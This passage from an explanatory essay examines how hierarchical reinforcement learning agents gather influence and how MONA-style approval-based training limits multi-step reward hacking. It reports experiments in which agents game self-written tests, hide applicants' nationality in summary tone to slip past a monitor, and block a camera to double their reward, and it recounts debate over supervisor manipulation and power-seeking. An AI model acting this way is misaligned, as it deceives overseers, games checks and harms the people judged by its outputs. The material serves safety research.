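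A hard cut-off is more dependable than discounting. If training episodes end after 16 steps and no later reward counts, the gate, 24 steps away, is worth 0 and the manager takes the door. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, prefer a cut-off for this reason, but they found two problems with it. If the window covers more than one step, rewards beyond it can still have an indirect effect, because they shape the agent's later actions inside the window. A shorter window also isn't always safer, because a short-sighted agent can take the first step of a harmful long plan by accident if that step brings an immediate reward. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91, so total reward doesn't rise steadily with the horizon.

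A cut-off rules out every task whose reward comes after it. It does not prevent influence that is useful before it, and engineers can undo it without changing the discount factor. A manager with a discount factor of 0.99 per command has a horizon of 800 steps if each command lasts 8 steps and 8,000 if each lasts 80. Adding a third level above the manager lengthens the horizon again. A limit of this kind would therefore have to apply to the whole system and be stated in clock time.

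### A narrower range of subgoals

Keeping the key out of the manager's reach is the only limit guaranteed to reduce the manager's influence. It also rules out every useful task that needs the key.

To limit the manager's long-run influence, the designer has to remove the behaviour itself from what the worker can be told to do, since more than one subgoal may produce it. In a task like Key-Chest, deleting the subgoal "hold the key" would change nothing, because the manager could still choose "go to the key's square", which has the same effect. The worker must also get no reward of its own for fetching the key. Dilokthanakul and colleagues' worker fetched it without being told to, because doing so earned points in the game.

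Checking subgoals one at a time misses what a series of them can do. Director has 16.8 million possible goals, which make about 280 trillion sequences of two, and a manager that writes its commands in ordinary language has no fixed list of subgoals. Restricting the subgoal space therefore works best for machines with narrow tasks. If a warehouse robot's manager can name only shelves and a loading bay, someone can work out in advance what any sequence of those commands could lead to.

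### Costs at both levels

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often keep costs separate from rewards. The agent then maximises its expected return subject to a budget:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where cₜ is the cost at step t, such as damage or fuel used, and d is the most the designer will accept.

A hierarchy needs such a budget at both levels. A worker that may do 1 unit of damage per command can do 50 units over 50 commands, so the manager needs a limit on the total. The manager can keep to that limit only if it receives the costs of each command. If it doesn't already observe those costs, this requires an exception to Dayan and Hinton's information hiding. A budget for expected cost also allows rare disasters, because a 1 per cent chance of a cost of 100 uses as much of the budget as a guaranteed cost of 1.

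Designers may find it simpler to subtract a penalty from the reward, but a large prize can outweigh a penalty too. Suppose the manager loses 50 points when the worker takes the key at step 8. With a γ of 0.99 per step, the route to the gate is still worth about 32, compared with 0.97 for the door. The penalty has to exceed about 84 before the manager avoids the key. A strict budget would rule out the key however large the prize, but it would also rule out every harmless use of it.

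In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed building fixed costs into a hierarchical planner. In his design, a world model predicts the outcomes of candidate plans, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The upper level plans in coarse terms, and the states it selects become targets for the level below. The designers write some of the cost terms, and learning can't alter them. A training penalty only shapes the behavior a network learns, whereas these fixed terms apply each time the system plans, including in situations it has never encountered.

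A cost term can prevent harm only if the world model predicts the harm and the cost term penalises it. The upper level's coarse description of the world may leave out the relevant fact, such as whether a block is wedged against the exit. Searching for the lowest-cost plan also favours plans whose harm the cost term fails to penalise, and a planner that searches better will find more of them.

### Rewarding the manager by approval

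The three limits above leave the manager learning from what its choices led to. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes that. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a in state sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]

In MONA it favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer estimates this without observing the action's consequences. The agent can still learn to take useful first steps in a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

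Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through a strategy that its designers would reject and that depends on at least two steps in combination. They trace which events lie on a causal path from an action to the rewards that count for it, and prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and the two rewards it receives for the current action. It still gains by making an action look better to the overseer than it is, so the method does not address single-step hacks such as flattery.

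### The three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three small tasks. In the two tasks that used language models, they gave both methods the same rewards.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness. It has no instruction to check how much of the problem they cover. The code earns the share of the tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character. The tests' own score has only a tenth of the weight of the code's, so an agent that lets their quality fall from 1 to 0 loses 0.1, and gains 0.2 if this lets it pass two more of them. (The model already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left training something to improve.)

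After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same easy test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its only test was a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's code sorted it. Leaving out the sorting function also made the ordinary agent's code eight characters shorter, which added 0.016 to its reward. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents received less measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

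The reason for this result is not entirely clear. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's main authors, faced the objection that ten copies of an easy test are all correct, so the first step should reward them as much as ten good tests. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones somewhat higher scores, despite its instructions, and that even if it had not, the agent would have had no particular incentive to move towards easy tests. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the good tests also depended on the scorer favouring them and on what the model already tended to write.

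In the second task, the agent first summarises a loan application, and a monitor penalises any hint of the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepts or rejects the application using only its summary, and receives a reward of 1 if its decision matches the record and −1 otherwise. In the invented records, every Welsh applicant was accepted and every English one rejected, while cash flow predicts the decision only 70 per cent of the time. An agent that decides by cash flow can therefore average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

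The MONA agents scored about that, and the ordinary agents scored more, although the monitor penalised neither. Swapping only the nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary agents' reward but hardly changed the MONA agents' reward. The ordinary agents had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For one applicant, who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary cited "a very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was listed as Welsh. When she was listed as English, with the same figures, it said she had very little disposable income and that her margin needed "careful consideration".

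The third task, which allows longer plans, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and earn the reward twice. The researchers took approval from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended and added varying amounts of random noise to it.

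Agents that optimised one step ahead did not learn to block the camera, and blocking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was some horizon at which it mostly did what the designers wanted. Agents that began training with a policy of always blocking the camera unlearned it under MONA. In a version with four translucent boxes, blocking the view could take up to three of them, and the more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before agents started blocking the camera.

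These tests are small, and the approver in the camera test was unusually well informed because it started from a correct solution to the task. A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because the ordinary agents never settled into the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

The protection comes from having the overseer judge an action without waiting to see how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

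| How the overseer arrives at approval | What training can still reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself | Steps that fit the overseer's own plan |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Steps whose use the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees but doesn't report as unwanted |
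| Finishes the task itself in a simulator and scores the result | Nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

They tested something close to the fourth in the loan task. A frozen model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the result served as the approval for the summary. The summariser again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model decided accordingly.

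This experiment has no manager or subgoals, but it bears directly on the pass-through argument. The frozen model was not learning, so reward from the hack could not reinforce its behavior over any horizon, yet it completed the hack. The part that trained on outcomes had learned to produce the result through the frozen model.

### MONA for the manager or for the worker

MONA's overseer has much the same role as a manager. Both consider long-run effects and give a short-sighted learner a reward it can earn immediately. But a manager learns which commands to give from the rewards that followed earlier ones, so if blocking the camera leads to more reward, the manager will learn to order it. An overseer who relies only on prediction does not learn from those rewards.

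If a designer applies MONA to the manager and treats each command as one step, the overseer's approval of the command replaces the learned value of the state in which the command ends. In the key-and-gate example, going through the door earns about 1 and fetching the key earns 0, so without approval the manager chooses the door. If the overseer wants the gate open and rates fetching the key at 2, the manager tells the worker to fetch the key. If the overseer doesn't know what the key is for, or doesn't want the gate open, it rates fetching the key at 0, and training gives the manager no incentive to give that command.

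The manager then gathers only the influence that its overseer can see a use for and accepts, which may still be a lot if the overseer is ambitious or careless.

The designer loses whatever capability depends on plans that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it. The loss is only partial, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value an expert would go on to achieve after each action, a MONA agent does at least as well as that expert, and that with perfect approval it finds the best possible policy.

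Director's manager sets six goals a second, too many for a person to rate, so the designer would need an automatic overseer, which the manager might learn to fool. Longer commands would give a person time to judge, but they would also make it easier for a hack to fit inside a single command, where MONA offers no protection. The overseer would also have to predict what the worker will do with each command, which is hard while the worker is still learning.

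Applying MONA only to the worker and training the manager on outcomes as usual removes most of the protection. Suppose that in the camera grid the intended solution takes 5 steps and the trick takes 15. The manager earns 0.95 for the first and 1.85 for the second, so it learns to order one box in front of the camera and then both into the hole. The worker earns its reward for each push. An overseer who rates the worker's individual moves might object to the first push as odd, but if the plan's steps were more ordinary, the overseer might not object to any of them. The worker would still have no incentive to run multi-step schemes of its own, but strict myopia already provided that benefit.

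Using the manager's critic as the worker's overseer would be worse, because the critic learned its values from outcomes. The worker would be trained towards whatever had led to high reward, including reward hacks, even though the setup looks like far-sighted approval of a short-sighted worker.

### The dispute over myopic training

Researchers had debated this idea for years before the experiments. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against training agents on immediate approval. He thought it would severely handicap them, because the supervisor has to predict the value of every action instead of waiting to see the result, and he doubted that it made them any safer.

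Part of his case is mathematical. Take any approval function M(s, a) and define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

An agent that maximises the long-run sum of R will assign each action the value M. Every short-sighted training scheme therefore has a corresponding far-sighted scheme with the same best policy, and if planning ahead helps an agent do well in one, it also helps in the other.

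His other main argument is about manipulation. Filan put a version of it to Lindner, in which an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time and a supervisor approves each paragraph by imagining the book it will lead to. If the imagined book contains propaganda for AI, the supervisor may approve the paragraph because the propaganda persuades them, or because they notice that the book would sell. Ngo added that if the supervisor's predictions are too vague to contain the propaganda, they are probably also too vague to train an agent for demanding work such as building a rocket, where the supervisor has to know months ahead which bolts the rocket will need.

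Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, accepted both the handicap and the mathematics. He also agreed that short-sighted training need not make an agent think short-sightedly. But he argued that small errors in a reward can create an incentive for catastrophe, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. For example, if a faulty sensor adds 0.01 to the reward at every step, an agent with a γ of 0.999 can collect a discounted total of 10 by staying beside it forever, which may be more than the task is worth. An error of 0.01 in the approval of one action changes the agent's choice only if another action's approval was within 0.01 of it.

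Ngo answered that the error to worry about is in the process that produces the approvals. If a supervisor overrates one distant state by 10, the mistake will raise the approval of every action that leads there. He also thought a supervisor that wants results will end up approving of actions that gain power. If it approves whatever it expects to yield more berries, and control over the field yields more berries, the agent learns to take control of the field. Shah replied that the supervisor would disapprove once it saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo said a reward could penalise the same behaviour if the supervisor was equally able to notice it.

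Alexander Turner, who led the POWER paper, agreed with Shah. He compared an agent that maximises a measure of how much fun he has in a day with one that maximises his approval of each action as a step towards a fun day. He thought the first would take over the world. The second would do so only if many separate judgements, each about a single action, all favoured parts of the same dangerous plan. He thought this was possible but was not convinced it would happen. Another reply pointed out that Ngo's formula works for any approval function, even a random one, and nobody expects an agent trained on random approval to seek power, so the existence of a far-sighted twin is little evidence of danger.

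Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that they differed on whether a supervisor can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought a supervisor could do this if it was more capable than the agent, for example because other AI systems were helping it.

Shah suggested that supervisors could look at how a whole attempt turned out before approving its individual steps. Ngo objected that this brings back the incentive for long manipulative plans. The loan experiment with the frozen decision-maker in the MONA paper supports Ngo's objection, and the paper, which Shah co-wrote, advises against approval based on outcomes.

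There is less evidence about errors in approval. The camera agents tolerated a good deal of random noise, which fits Shah's view, though very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval. Ngo was worried about systematic mistakes, which are harder to handle than random noise, and none of the three experiments used an overseer with a consistent false belief about where a plan would lead.

Ngo's berry argument seems right but incomplete when applied to a manager. Approval doesn't remove the incentive to gather influence if the overseer wants what the influence can achieve. But it lets the overseer refuse each step before the system benefits from it, whereas training a manager on outcomes gives the overseer no such chance.

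### Rules for systems made of parts

A regulator might try to limit far-sighted AI by limiting the horizon of each trained part, but a hierarchy could satisfy that rule and still carry out very long plans. If each level made ten decisions, as in Levy and colleagues' robots, and each action lasted one second, six levels could follow a plan of a million seconds, or more than eleven days. A designer could also replace the manager with a hand-written search program that picks subgoals for strictly myopic workers, so that no trained part had a long horizon. In the most extreme case, from MONA's theory, an agent with a one-step objective and perfect approval behaves exactly like the best far-sighted agent.

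A 2024 proposal in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell is a good test case. They argued that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it predicts will better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

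A worker like Director's doesn't fit that description, but the manager and worker together do. The definition covers the combined system if regulators apply it to everything that runs together. If they apply it to each part separately, a developer could point out that the manager, which has the long horizon, doesn't act on the environment directly, and that the worker, which does, has a horizon of only two seconds.

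A MONA-trained manager is harder to classify. If people approve its commands by predicting where the commands will lead, much of the foresight comes from those people, and the system pursues long plans only as far as they can follow them. If a program computes the approval by running each plan to the end and scoring the result, the whole system prefers whatever works best over the long run, which is what Cohen and his co-authors want to prevent. The manager's training objective covers a single step in both cases, so a regulator would have to find out how the approval was produced.
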